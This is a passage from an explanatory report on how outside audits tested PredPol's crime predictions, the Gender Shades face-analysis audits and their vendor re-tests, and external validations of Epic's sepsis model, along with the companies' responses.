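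That run assumed that extra patrols would not change the number of crimes the police recorded. Lum and Isaac next simulated officers who find more crime wherever they are sent. Each day they added 20% to the recorded crimes in the flagged squares and fed the larger numbers into later forecasts. The predicted crime rate in flagged squares rose further and further above the rate elsewhere. This is expected from the formula, because each added record raises a square's boost for days and its background rate for a year. But the 20% was an assumption, and Lum and Isaac had no measurements of how many more crimes a real patrol would record.

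### The company's objection and the founders' own study

In Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, objected that the company did not predict drug crimes, because police can enforce drug laws more strictly in some neighbourhoods than in others. Lum replied in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, which she wrote for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a non-profit organisation. She said that she and Isaac had picked drug crime because they could check the police records against the health survey. She added that they had not meant to single out PredPol, and that any reasonable model trained on the same records would have made very similar predictions.

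Other readers pointed out that people do not always use drugs at home, where the synthetic population placed them. Lum answered that about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession rather than dealing, and that most drug use takes place indoors, in homes or at social gatherings. Street use and dealing probably account for some of the clustering in the arrest records, but they seem unlikely to explain a 200-fold difference. The feedback simulation does not depend on where drug users live.

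PredPol's founders published a more substantial objection in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018). The paper argued that most software of this kind relies on crimes that the public reports, such as burglary and robbery, so any feedback loop would send police towards the places where residents call for help. Lum had already responded to a similar point, arguing that residents of different neighbourhoods report crime at different rates, so these records are skewed too.

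Her answer supports the claim that the formula reproduces whatever skew the records contain. It gives less support to the claim of a feedback loop, which requires patrols to increase the number of recorded crimes. The loop is a much greater danger for some crimes than for others. Officers discover drug possession by searching people, so more patrols can easily produce more records. But a victim usually reports a burglary whether or not a patrol is nearby, and if patrols deter burglars, as PredPol claimed, they would reduce the number of records.

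Brantingham and colleagues also had data from real patrols. During the Los Angeles trials, officers were randomly given either the software's map or an analyst's each day, without knowing which. Over 510 days in three divisions, the shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between software days and analyst days. About twice as many arrests occurred inside the boxes marked by the software as inside those marked by analysts, but more crime occurred there too. Arrests per crime were about the same in two divisions and lower with the software in the third.

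This is good evidence that the software did not make arrests in Los Angeles much more unequal than the analysts' maps did. But as Brantingham and colleagues acknowledged, it can't show whether policing was fair under either, because the software and the analysts may have had the same bias. The study counted only arrests, so it would have missed extra stops and searches. The trials covered burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles. For crimes that police have discretion to pursue, Brantingham and colleagues wrote, "pessimism may be warranted", which comes close to conceding Lum and Isaac's point about drugs.

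In a second study, in 2018, a team led by one of the founders estimated what the algorithm would have done in Indianapolis. According to The Markup, an American investigative technology newsroom, the team found that Latino residents would have received two to four times as much patrol as white residents, and Black residents 1.5 to 2.5 times as much. The researchers devised a version that spread patrols more evenly but predicted less accurately. MacDonald later said the company had not adopted it because it would reduce protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims. The company also did not give the study to its police customers, because it considered the work academic and independent of PredPol.

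### From the formula to the product

Lum and Isaac's Oakland study showed that if the records are skewed, PredPol's published method sends police back to the places those records already over-represent. They almost certainly had the right formula, because Brantingham and colleagues restated it when discussing the study and identified it as the one from the Los Angeles trials. But PredPol's customers also chose which crimes to predict and how many shifts to cover, and their officers could follow the maps or ignore them. Oakland's police did not use the software, so the study could not show how these decisions played out in practice.

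PredPol's real predictions became available by accident, because the LAPD's public website linked to cloud storage that PredPol had left without a password. The storage held maps for dozens of police forces. Gizmodo, a technology news site, found it, and reporters from Gizmodo and The Markup downloaded the contents in June 2020 and again in January 2021. They collected 7.8 million predictions for 70 jurisdictions, some of them abroad. They kept only American police and sheriff's departments with at least six months of data, and only predictions from the dates when each department used the software. This left more than 5.9 million predictions for 38 departments.

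The reporters compared the predictions with census data for block groups, areas of about 600 to 3,000 residents. In each jurisdiction, they looked at the 5% of block groups with the most predictions and the 5% with the fewest. To allow for sampling error in the census data, they reported the lowest count consistent with that error.

| Compared with the jurisdiction as a whole | Jurisdictions (of 38) |
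|---|---:|
| Most-targeted areas had a larger share of Black or Latino residents | 32 |
| Most-targeted areas had a larger share of households earning $45,000 or less | 27 |
| Most-targeted areas had a larger share of white residents | 8 |
| Least-targeted areas had a larger share of white residents | 28 |

Some areas received predictions almost constantly. In Jacksonville, Texas, the software predicted an assault or a vehicle burglary 12,187 times in under two years in one block group of 1,810 people, at least 62% of whom were Black or Latino. The pattern was weaker across whole cities than at the extremes. The median correlation of a block group's predictions with its Black population was 0.16, and with its white population −0.26. The pattern did not hold in ten jurisdictions, in some cases because many predictions fell on shopping-centre car parks or main roads in wealthier, whiter areas.

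The leaked maps also undermined MacDonald's reply to Lum and Isaac. The Markup found that four police forces had used the software to predict drug crimes between 2018 and 2021. The force in Piscataway, New Jersey, received nearly 9,600 of these predictions. MacDonald said that the company advised new customers against predicting drug crimes but left the decision to them. Piscataway's police chief did not recall that advice.

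MacDonald called the data "erroneous" and "incomplete", though he accepted that the reports appeared to come from PredPol. He did not explain what was missing. The errors he named were duplicate shifts in Jacksonville and test reports that the software had generated for at least 20 departments after they stopped using it. The reporters had already removed the predictions that fell outside the dates of use, and they kept the Jacksonville predictions because the police there had received them. MacDonald offered the reporters free use of the software on public crime data if they dropped the leaked data, but they declined.

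MacDonald said that the software had no information about who lived in an area, and argued that some neighbourhoods received more boxes because their residents reported more crime. The Markup countered with federal surveys showing that victims reported only 40% of violent crimes to the police in 2020. White victims were less likely than Black or Latino victims to report violence, and people earning $50,000 or more reported crimes 12% less often than those earning $25,000 or less. Because the software lists only the highest-ranked boxes, even a small difference in recorded crime can decide which neighbourhood gets nearly all of them.

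Still, the leaked data cannot show whether the predictions reflected biased records or real differences in crime. The reporters had real predictions, which Lum and Isaac lacked, but they had no outside estimate of where burglaries and assaults occurred, comparable to the one Lum and Isaac used for drug use. They also did not know what officers had done with the maps. In the 11 places that supplied arrest records, arrest rates in the predicted areas were the same on days with and without a prediction, so the maps may have had little effect on police work.

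### Testing accuracy in Plainfield

The reporters had not tried to measure accuracy in 2021, because a correct prediction can look like a mistake if a patrol arrives and scares the offender away. To account for this, they needed records of which boxes officers had visited. Only Plainfield, New Jersey, had supplied enough, and its records showed so few visits that the reporters thought data were missing. Police officials then explained that the department had hardly used the software.

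This made Plainfield a good place for a test. The Markup's *How we assessed the accuracy of predictive policing software* (2023) reports that officers visited only 129 of the 23,760 boxes that the software produced between February and December 2018. The reporters excluded those boxes and checked the rest for crimes of the predicted type during the predicted shift. They widened each box to 600 feet to allow for imprecise addresses.

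Each prediction covered one box on the map for a shift of more than 11 hours. Fewer than 100 predictions matched a reported crime, a success rate below 0.5%. The rate was 0.6% for robbery and aggravated assault and 0.1% for burglary.

These percentages make the formula look worse than it was, because Plainfield received 80 boxes a day for crimes that the police recorded about once a day. If each of the 336 relevant crimes had fallen in exactly one box, the success rate would have been only 1.4%. The share of crimes that the software anticipated, 34 of 336 or 10%, is more informative. It is slightly above the best result in the founders' own trials, although Plainfield had more boxes per day than a Los Angeles division and the reporters had enlarged the boxes.

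The Markup concluded that the software did slightly better than throwing darts at a map, but it did not report how many crimes randomly placed boxes would have caught. The test is stronger evidence against the product as Plainfield bought it. The city's contract listed $20,500 for the first year and $15,500 for an extension, and the police received far more boxes than there were crimes to prevent. Captain David Guarino said in The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) that the money might have been better spent on a mentoring programme for children. Geolitica did not respond to the findings.

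### Why police forces stopped using it

Some customers left PredPol before any outsider had re-run its algorithm. In 2014 a police lieutenant in Milpitas, California, called the software "time consuming and impractical" and found no evidence that it had significantly reduced crime. Mic reported that police in Richmond, California, did not renew their contract after double-digit increases in crime. It also reported that Burbank's police stopped relying on the maps after a survey found very low morale, which officers blamed partly on the new patrol orders.

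By the time The Markup and Gizmodo published their investigation in 2021, only 15 of the 38 departments were still customers, and two of those had stopped using the software. The investigation therefore cannot have caused the other 23 to leave. The departments that gave reasons mostly complained that the software was useless or repeated what officers already knew. Only the police in Elgin, Illinois, expressed concern about the racial and income disparities, and they had already dropped the software.

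Los Angeles is harder to judge. In 2019 the LAPD's inspector general could not determine whether PredPol reduced crime, partly because the records of officers' time in the boxes were too vague, according to MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can’t measure PredPol’s effect on crime*. The same year, UCLA graduate students urged the city's police commissioners to reject Brantingham's research as not objective, and the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a campaign group, collected signatures from 450 academics opposing the software. The LAPD stopped using it in April 2020. According to BuzzFeed News, Police Chief Michel Moore attributed the decision to budget cuts during the COVID-19 pandemic, while the coalition's Hamid Khan credited the group's organising. The pandemic explains the timing better than the campaign does, but a department looking for savings is more likely to cut a product that its inspector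 general cannot show to work and that brings protesters to its meetings.

Critique had a clearer effect on city law. In June 2020, Santa Cruz, California, where PredPol was based, became the first American city to ban predictive policing. Its mayor, Justin Cummings, gave racial bias as the reason in The Jerusalem Post's *California city bans predictive policing in US first*. New Orleans followed in December and Oakland in January 2021. But Santa Cruz's police had stopped using PredPol in 2017, amid doubts about its effectiveness, according to SCL's *Californian city could be the first USA municipality to ban predictive policing* (2020). The company supported the ban, and MacDonald said in the Los Angeles Times's *Santa Cruz becomes the first U.S. city to ban predictive policing* (2020) that PredPol was not racially biased and so met the ordinance's conditions. Oakland's ban may have mattered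 more, because its mayor had repeatedly sought more than $150,000 to buy the software.

Geolitica began to sell packages without automated predictions. In 2022 it offered San Ramon, California, three levels of service. Only the most expensive included predictions, and the city's police chose the cheapest. In 2023 WIRED reported that Geolitica would shut down at the end of the year. SoundThinking, which sells the gunshot detector ShotSpotter, had already hired Geolitica's engineers by August, so the Plainfield results, published that October, came too late to have caused the closure. SoundThinking told The Markup that it had not bought the crime-prediction code. It took over Geolitica's customers and moved them to its own patrol software. In 2018 it had bought HunchLab, one of PredPol's competitors in crime prediction.

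## Gender Shades: naming companies and testing them again

Gender Shades was an audit of commercial software that guesses from a photograph whether a person is male or female. Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab and Timnit Gebru of Microsoft Research published it in February 2018 and named the three companies whose products they had tested. That August, Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji tested the three companies' products again, along with those of two other companies. The critics of COMPAS and PredPol had no comparable follow-up test.

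The three products came from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, which calls its software Face++. A developer could send each one a photograph through an API and receive a label of male or female. This is a form of face analysis, which estimates traits such as age or gender. Face recognition instead compares faces to identify people, and police use it to look for suspects. The companies and their critics later argued about how much errors in face analysis reveal about face recognition.

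Buolamwini had a personal reason to study such software. In *Facial Recognition Technology (Part 1)*, Buolamwini (2019) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that a face-analysis program had failed to detect her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask.

### The parliamentarians' photographs

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) first checked two collections of photographs that researchers used to test facial analysis software. Lighter-skinned people made up 80% of one and 86% of the other. Only 4.4% of the people in the first collection were darker-skinned women, so a product could misclassify all of them and still score more than 95% overall.

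They therefore built their own test set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose three African countries where most people had dark skin and three Nordic countries where most had light skin, all with many women in parliament. The members were public figures, and their parliaments had published the portraits under permissive licences.

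Buolamwini and Gebru sorted the portraits by skin type because racial categories differ between countries and each covers many complexions. They used the six-type Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to classify skin and assess the risk of skin cancer. Three people labelled the portraits and a dermatologist decided the final labels. The researchers counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker, so most one-step labelling errors would not change a person's group. They assigned gender from names, titles and appearance. They used only two gender categories because the products did, so the audit could not measure errors for people who fit neither.

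They ran the test in April and May 2017, using the APIs as any developer would. This gave them the model's results without the effects of an app built on top of it, and carried less legal risk than using a product in ways its owner had not advertised. The table gives the share of each group that the software labelled with the wrong gender.

| | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
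|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

(The paper defines these error rates as one minus positive predictive value, but its totals only add up if they are the share of each group misclassified.)

Darker-skinned women appeared in 21% of the portraits but accounted for more than 60% of each product's errors. IBM's software misclassified about 94 of the 271 portraits of darker-skinned women. For women with the darkest skin type, the highest error rate among the products was 47%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

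The African portraits tended to have lower resolution and more varied poses than the European ones, so poor photographs might have caused the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this by looking only at South Africa, whose parliament had good, consistent portraits of people with a wide range of skin types. The products misclassified between 24% and 36% of the darker-skinned women and at most 1.6% of the lighter-skinned men. Microsoft's software misclassified only darker-skinned women. Image quality therefore cannot explain most of the difference. The researchers did not conclude that skin colour alone was responsible, since the training data may also have lacked the face shapes or hairstyles common among these women.

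### A private warning before publication

Security researchers who find a flaw in software often warn its maker privately and set a date for publication, a practice called coordinated disclosure. Buolamwini and Gebru used a similar procedure to report bias. On 19 December 2017 they sent the three companies a version of the paper that did not name them, and told them when the paper would become public. The New York Times named the companies 52 days later, on 9 February 2018. Buolamwini presented the results at an academic conference on 24 February and included IBM's figures for its updated software.

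IBM and Microsoft replied before publication, but Megvii did not. According to the business news site Quartz, IBM sent a long statement about a new version of its service, and Microsoft said it had already taken steps to improve accuracy.

Earlier tests had often hidden vendors' names or examined only one vendor. Naming three competitors gave each a reason to keep up with the others and gave journalists a ranking to report. Gebru worked for Microsoft, one of the three, so at least one of its employees knew the results before the formal warning. Microsoft's product also did best in the first test, but it did best again in the re-test, in which Gebru took no part.

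### The re-test of August 2018

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test on 21 August 2018 with the same portraits. They added Amazon, because police forces were using its face recognition, and Kairos, a small American company whose chief executive had responded publicly to the first audit. The error gap in the table is a product's error rate for the group it classified worst minus its error rate for the group it classified best.

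| Company | Error gap, May 2017 (points) | Error gap, August 2018 (points) | Error for darker-skinned women, August 2018 | Days from private warning to new version |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **Named in February 2018** | | | | |
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 | 1.5% | 189 |
| Face++ | 33.7 | 3.6 | 4.1% | 190 |
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 | 17.0% | 66 |
| **Not named** | | | | |
| Kairos | Not measured | 22.5 | 22.5% | – |
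| Amazon | Not measured | 31.4 | 31.4% | – |

All three named companies had released new versions, and most of the improvement was for darker-skinned women. Overall error fell by between 5.7 and 8.3 percentage points, so the companies did not have to sacrifice accuracy elsewhere. Darker-skinned women still had the highest error rate with every product. Buolamwini told Congress that even a gap of a few points affects many people when companies apply the software to millions of faces.

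The rates exclude photographs in which the software found no face. A product that failed to detect dark-skinned faces, as happened to Buolamwini before she put on the white mask, would not score worse for those failures.

### Two error rates for the same IBM service

IBM had tested its new software on photographs it had assembled to resemble the benchmark and announced an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, but Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%.

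Most of the difference probably comes from which labels each side counted. IBM's software gives a confidence score with each label, and the company counted only labels scoring above 99%. The auditors counted every label. In an invented example, a product labels 100 darker-skinned women and gets 17 wrong. It is more than 99% confident about 58 of them, and only two of those labels are wrong. Its error rate is 17% if all the labels count and 3.4% if only the confident ones do.

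Leaving out uncertain labels can be reasonable, since a developer may choose to ignore them, but the reader also needs to know how many people the software could not label confidently and who they were. In the 2017 audit, IBM's confidence scores were close to 1 for lighter-skinned people and ranged from about 0.75 to 1 for darker-skinned women. A 99% threshold would have excluded many more of the darker-skinned women, for whom the software was least accurate, than of the lighter-skinned people.

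Quartz quoted IBM as claiming "a nearly tenfold increase in accuracy". That ratio appears to come from dividing the auditors' original error rate of 34.7%, which included every label, by IBM's own figure of 3.46%, which left some out. The error rate had halved under the auditors' method.

### How much the naming achieved

IBM may have begun its fix before it knew of the findings. In its February 2018 statement, the company said it had been working on the new service for nine months, which puts the start around May 2017, seven months before the warning. Outsiders could not check this claim, and it suited IBM. The audit may still have influenced how IBM finished and presented the work. In the World Economic Forum's *AI facial recognition works better for white skin* (2018), Ruchir Puri, chief architect of IBM's Watson AI system, described the new model as much more balanced "across the benchmark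 that Joy was looking at".

Microsoft is a more convincing case. It announced its new version on 26 June 2018, as Fortune (2018) reported, so it had six months after the warning to retrain the software. According to the trade news site Biometric Update, the company revised its training and test data, began collecting more varied photographs and improved the classifier. Microsoft referred to Gender Shades in its announcement and claimed to have cut errors for people with darker skin by up to 20 times. The re-test confirmed an improvement, with an error rate for darker-skinned women about 14 times lower than before. Megvii released its new version a day after Microsoft and had the largest fall in its error gap, but without a statement from the company it is hard to know why.

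Kairos and Amazon served as a comparison because Gender Shades had not named them. Their error gaps in August 2018 resembled those of the named companies in 2017, as one would expect if naming had caused the improvement. But nobody had tested either company in 2017. If Kairos had a gap of 40 points then, it improved by as much as IBM without being named. Two companies are also a small comparison group, and Kairos's chief executive clearly knew about the audit. Raji and Buolamwini acknowledged that they could not draw conclusions about how fast the unnamed products had improved.

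The comparison also cannot separate the effect of the private warning from that of the public naming, because the same three companies received both. Microsoft might have fixed its product after the warning alone. Telling the two effects apart would have required a company that was warned but not named, and the study had none.

Amazon made what it called a significant set of improvements to its face recognition in November 2018, before Raji and Buolamwini published Amazon's results on 24 January 2019. The update therefore could not have been a response to the publication, but it could have been a response to outside critics. Buolamwini had emailed Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, that summer, according to Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon’s Wrath* (2019). The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had also tested Amazon's face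 recognition and was campaigning against its sale to police.

### Whether the companies had fixed more than the test

Companies may also have improved their scores by tuning their products to this benchmark. The researchers had not given the portraits to any company before the re-test, but the portraits were on public websites, and the paper explained how to assemble and label them.

*Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) used different photographs, 20 each of 80 celebrities divided equally among the same four groups. In October 2019, the researchers used them to test systems from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai, a company no earlier audit had included.

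| | Error gap in guessing gender (points) | Error gap in guessing age (points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Microsoft | 0.25 | 29.47 |
| Amazon | 0.50 | 29.10 |
| Clarifai | 19.10 | 11.21 |

Microsoft and Amazon classified gender almost perfectly, so their improvement extended beyond portraits of parliamentarians. The test may have been easy for them, because the pictures came from a public dataset of famous people that companies could have used in training. Clarifai still had a large gap, so general progress in the field had not removed the problem at every company by 2019.

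Microsoft's and Amazon's software still guessed age far less accurately for darker-skinned women than for the group it classified best. A guess counted as correct if it was within eight years. Raji and colleagues suggested that audits may lead companies to fix only the task that outsiders have measured in public. The results fit that explanation, but lower overall accuracy on age also accounts for part of the contrast with gender. A product that gets 99.9% of genders right cannot have a large gap between groups, while Microsoft guessed only 74% of ages correctly and Amazon 58%. A firmer conclusion would need measurements of the age gap from before the first audit.

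Face detection had similar problems. VentureBeat reported that a later study found Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's systems had higher error rates for people who were older, looked masculine or had darker skin, and for photographs taken in dim light.

### Amazon's objections

Microsoft and IBM had accepted the first audit's findings, but Amazon disputed the re-test the day after publication. In a post titled *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, Matt Wood, who ran AI at Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, called the research misleading. Rekognition is Amazon's face-analysis and face-recognition service.

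Wood's main objection was that the researchers had tested face analysis and drawn conclusions about face recognition, which uses different technology and training data. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, agreed in its *Note to Press* (2019), comparing the two to "apple trees and apple sauce".

Buolamwini replied that companies should check every system that analyses faces for bias, and that police can use a gender label to narrow a search. Twenty-six researchers defended her and Raji in an open letter. They included Yoshua Bengio, a recent winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Anima Anandkumar, a former principal scientist at AWS. Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition* summarises their argument that face analysis and face recognition are related, so bias in one is a reason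 to worry about the other. That is a good reason to test face recognition, but Amazon was right that the audit had not done so, since it measured how often the software got a person's gender wrong, not how often it matched a face to the wrong person.

Wood also complained that the researchers had not stated a confidence threshold. Amazon advised police to act only on matches with at least 99% confidence. But a spokesperson for the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, which used Rekognition, told Gizmodo, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold." The office later added that it used the results only as leads and that officers made the decisions. In a reply covered in Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*, Buolamwini pointed out that software can be wrong even when it reports high confidence.

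Amazon's third objection, that the test had used an outdated version, was true by January 2019. The researchers had tested the service in August, three months before the November update. Buolamwini asked how many customers had moved to the new version, since some keep using old ones.

Finally, Wood reported two tests that Amazon had run. In the first, the new version predicted the gender of more than 12,000 people, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups. Its accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. The 26 researchers objected that ethnicity is a poor substitute for skin type. For example, an African American group could consist largely of lighter-skinned people, and Amazon had not published the photographs. Still, the celebrity test nine months later supports Amazon's claim that the new version was much better at predicting gender.

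In the second test, Amazon compared photographs from parliamentary websites with a collection of a million other faces and found no false matches at a 99% confidence threshold. Wood did not report the demographic make-up of the million faces. If few of them were dark-skinned women, the software had few chances to confuse one dark-skinned woman with another. He also did not report how many true matches the software would have missed at that threshold.

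Wood wrote that Amazon could not reproduce the study and that its researchers had not accepted Amazon's offers to collaborate. The 26 researchers replied that the benchmark was available under licence, and that IBM and Microsoft, which could not license it, had built comparable tests from the paper's description.

### Testing recognition itself

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, published better evidence on face recognition later in 2019. It examined 189 algorithms, which covered most of the industry. In one task, the algorithms decided whether two photographs showed the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white faces, depending on the algorithm. African American women often had the highest rate.

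These results supported the researchers' warning that bias in face analysis was a reason to suspect bias in face recognition. They did not settle the dispute about Rekognition, because Amazon had not submitted it. Wood had said that customers could not download Rekognition to test it outside AWS, though he welcomed working with NIST on a suitable test.

### More faces in the training data

The companies mostly treated the problem as a shortage of varied data. Axios' *IBM releases image data to improve facial recognition AI* (June 2018) reported that IBM was labelling a million photographs from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, and using their location tags to include people from more countries. IBM released the labels in January 2019 in a dataset called Diversity in Faces, so that other developers could reduce bias.

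The photographs carried Creative Commons licences, which allow reuse, but Raji and colleagues objected that neither the people who uploaded the pictures nor the people in them had agreed to join a face-recognition dataset. The audit was intended to protect darker-skinned people, but it also gave companies a reason to collect more of their faces. Raji and colleagues warned that the demand for more varied data falls most heavily on the groups that the data lacked, and described a start-up that had obtained access to millions of Zimbabweans' faces through a deal with their government.

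Raji and colleagues also questioned whether accuracy was the right goal. Software that sorts everyone into male or female can harm transgender people even when it works as designed. More accurate recognition can make surveillance more effective. In May 2019 Buolamwini asked Congress to halt police use of face recognition, regardless of its accuracy, until lawmakers had passed suitable rules.

### The halts to police sales

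Campaigners and politicians used the audit to argue for restrictions. Amazon shareholders cited it in a letter asking the company to stop selling face recognition to police, and Kamala Harris, then a senator, cited it in letters to federal agencies. In May 2019, San Francisco banned its city agencies from using the technology. Oakland and Somerville, Massachusetts, passed similar bans that year.

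In June 2020, during protests across the United States against racism and police violence, three companies changed their policies within days of one another. IBM left the face-recognition market and shut down its API. Amazon stopped police use of its product for a year. Microsoft repeated that it would not let police use its face recognition until Congress passed a law governing it.

The protests best explain the timing, but Quartz's *Why IBM abandoned its facial recognition program* (2020) traces IBM's decision partly to Gender Shades. The audit also helps to explain why companies under pressure over racism gave up this product in particular, because by then they had spent more than two years answering questions about how it performed on darker-skinned people. Improved accuracy does not explain the halts, since Microsoft and Amazon stopped or refused police sales after nearly closing the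 gap that the auditors measured.

The companies' policies have since diverged. Amazon extended its pause indefinitely in May 2021. In June 2022 Microsoft announced that it would withdraw features that guessed a person's gender, age or emotions. These included the kind of product that Buolamwini and Gebru had tested. Microsoft also kept its ban on US police departments using its face recognition. In 2023 reporters revealed that IBM had signed a contract to build a biometrics system with face matching for the UK Home Office. IBM said the contract was consistent with its 2020 decision, which it said applied to general-purpose face recognition.

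## The Epic Sepsis Model: hospitals check a vendor's claims

The Epic Sepsis Model estimates how likely a hospital patient is to develop sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, reports that 1.7 million American adults develop sepsis each year. About a third of the patients who die in American hospitals have sepsis. Prompt treatment saves lives, but the early symptoms are vague and doctors often miss them.

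The model runs inside Epic Systems' electronic health records, which 56% of US hospitals and health systems used in 2021. It gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 15 or 20 minutes. Staff see an alert when the score reaches a threshold the hospital chose. The first version, which Epic released in 2018, was a logistic regression that used data such as age, test results and medication. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic built it on data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

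Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic paid hospitals that adopted it, according to *AI Transparency*, an Ethics Unwrapped case study from the University of Texas.

ProPublica had needed open-records requests to test COMPAS, but hospitals could carry out an external validation of Epic's model with their own records.

### The Michigan study of 2021

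In June 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues published such a test in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They studied 38,455 hospitalisations over ten months in 2018 and 2019 at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. The model missed 67% of those cases (1,709), even though it produced alerts for 18% of all hospitalisations.

The AUROC was 0.63, far below Epic's range. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that only 12% of the patients with alerts had sepsis. Staff who checked each patient only at the first alert would have had to examine eight people to find one case.

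Michigan was not unusual in this respect. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarises a later study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine other hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists that study's results, which ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The two hospitals where sepsis was most common, at 12% of encounters, had the lowest results.

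Epic disputed the Michigan study. In a statement quoted in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses better because it would reduce false positives. Michigan Medicine sent alerts at a score of 6, within Epic's suggested range of 5 to 8, according to Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues' *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024). A higher threshold would also have missed more than 67% of the cases, and it could not have raised the AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold.

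Epic also objected, in Tech Brew's *Study* (2021), that the researchers had skipped "the required validation, analysis, and tuning that organizations need to do before deployment". But a hospital that did that validation would have found what the Michigan researchers found. The main adjustment it could then make was to choose a better threshold, since the weights in the first version were fixed.

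### When does sepsis begin?

Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came from how each side defined sepsis. Epic counted patients whom hospitals billed for sepsis, and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Singh objected that billing practices vary between hospitals and that clinicians miss cases. His team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which rely on clinical signs. He accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong given the definition it used.

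Some evidence supports that concession. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Cull and colleagues that identified sepsis from diagnosis codes and found an AUROC of 0.83 for the original model, the top of Epic's range. Dutta and colleagues also compared three clinical definitions using one set of scores from a later version of the model. Its AUROC was 0.94 under Medicare's definition, 0.89 under an international one and 0.85 under the CDC's.

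The timing of the scores also matters. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 10:00 and orders antibiotics, the patient meets the formal criteria at 11:00, and the model's score crosses the threshold at 14:00. A test that uses every score from the hospital stay would count this as a success, although the alert came too late to help. Even a test that uses only scores up to 11:00 would count a success if the score crossed the threshold at 10:30, after the doctor had already acted.

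Kamran and colleagues measured how much this matters, using 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine between 2018 and 2020. They took each patient's highest score up to a cut-off, then moved the cut-off earlier. The earliest cut-off was the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test doctors use when they suspect sepsis).

| Scores included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Positive predictive value |
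|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign that doctors suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had ordered one of these tests or treatments before the patient met the criteria. Before such an order, the model ranked patients no better than chance. Kamran and colleagues suspected that its inputs, which included antibiotics, had let it pick up what doctors already believed. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* says the model may have been "cribbing doctors' suspicions".

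The fall may also have occurred because any model has less information early in a patient's stay. To check, the researchers built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, and ignored doctors' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, when they excluded scores from after the first order, so lack of early information probably explains much of the drop. But Epic's model fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47, as one would expect if it also depended on doctors' decisions.

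### The redesign of 2022

Epic released a second version in 2022. It replaced the logistic regression with gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Such a model can learn combinations that no developer specified, for example that a blood-pressure reading matters more in patients with a fever.

Epic also changed its definition of sepsis to Sepsis-3, an international definition that requires a suspected infection and a marked decline in organ function. Researchers usually identify the suspected infection from antibiotics combined with an order for a culture (a laboratory test for microbes). Hospitals could also now train the model on their own patients' records. Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, trained it on about 250,000 past encounters.

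Epic said that it had begun developing the new version in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared (Becker's Hospital Review, *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*). Outsiders could not check that date, or IBM's similar claim after Gender Shades, the other case with measurements from before and after a fix. If the date is right, neither the published study nor the press coverage that followed started the redesign. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Transparency Case Study 1* (2025) lists an investigation of Epic's algorithms that STAT, a medical news site, published on 26 July 2021. That September, STAT reported on how the sepsis model's use of data on antibiotics might explain its errors.

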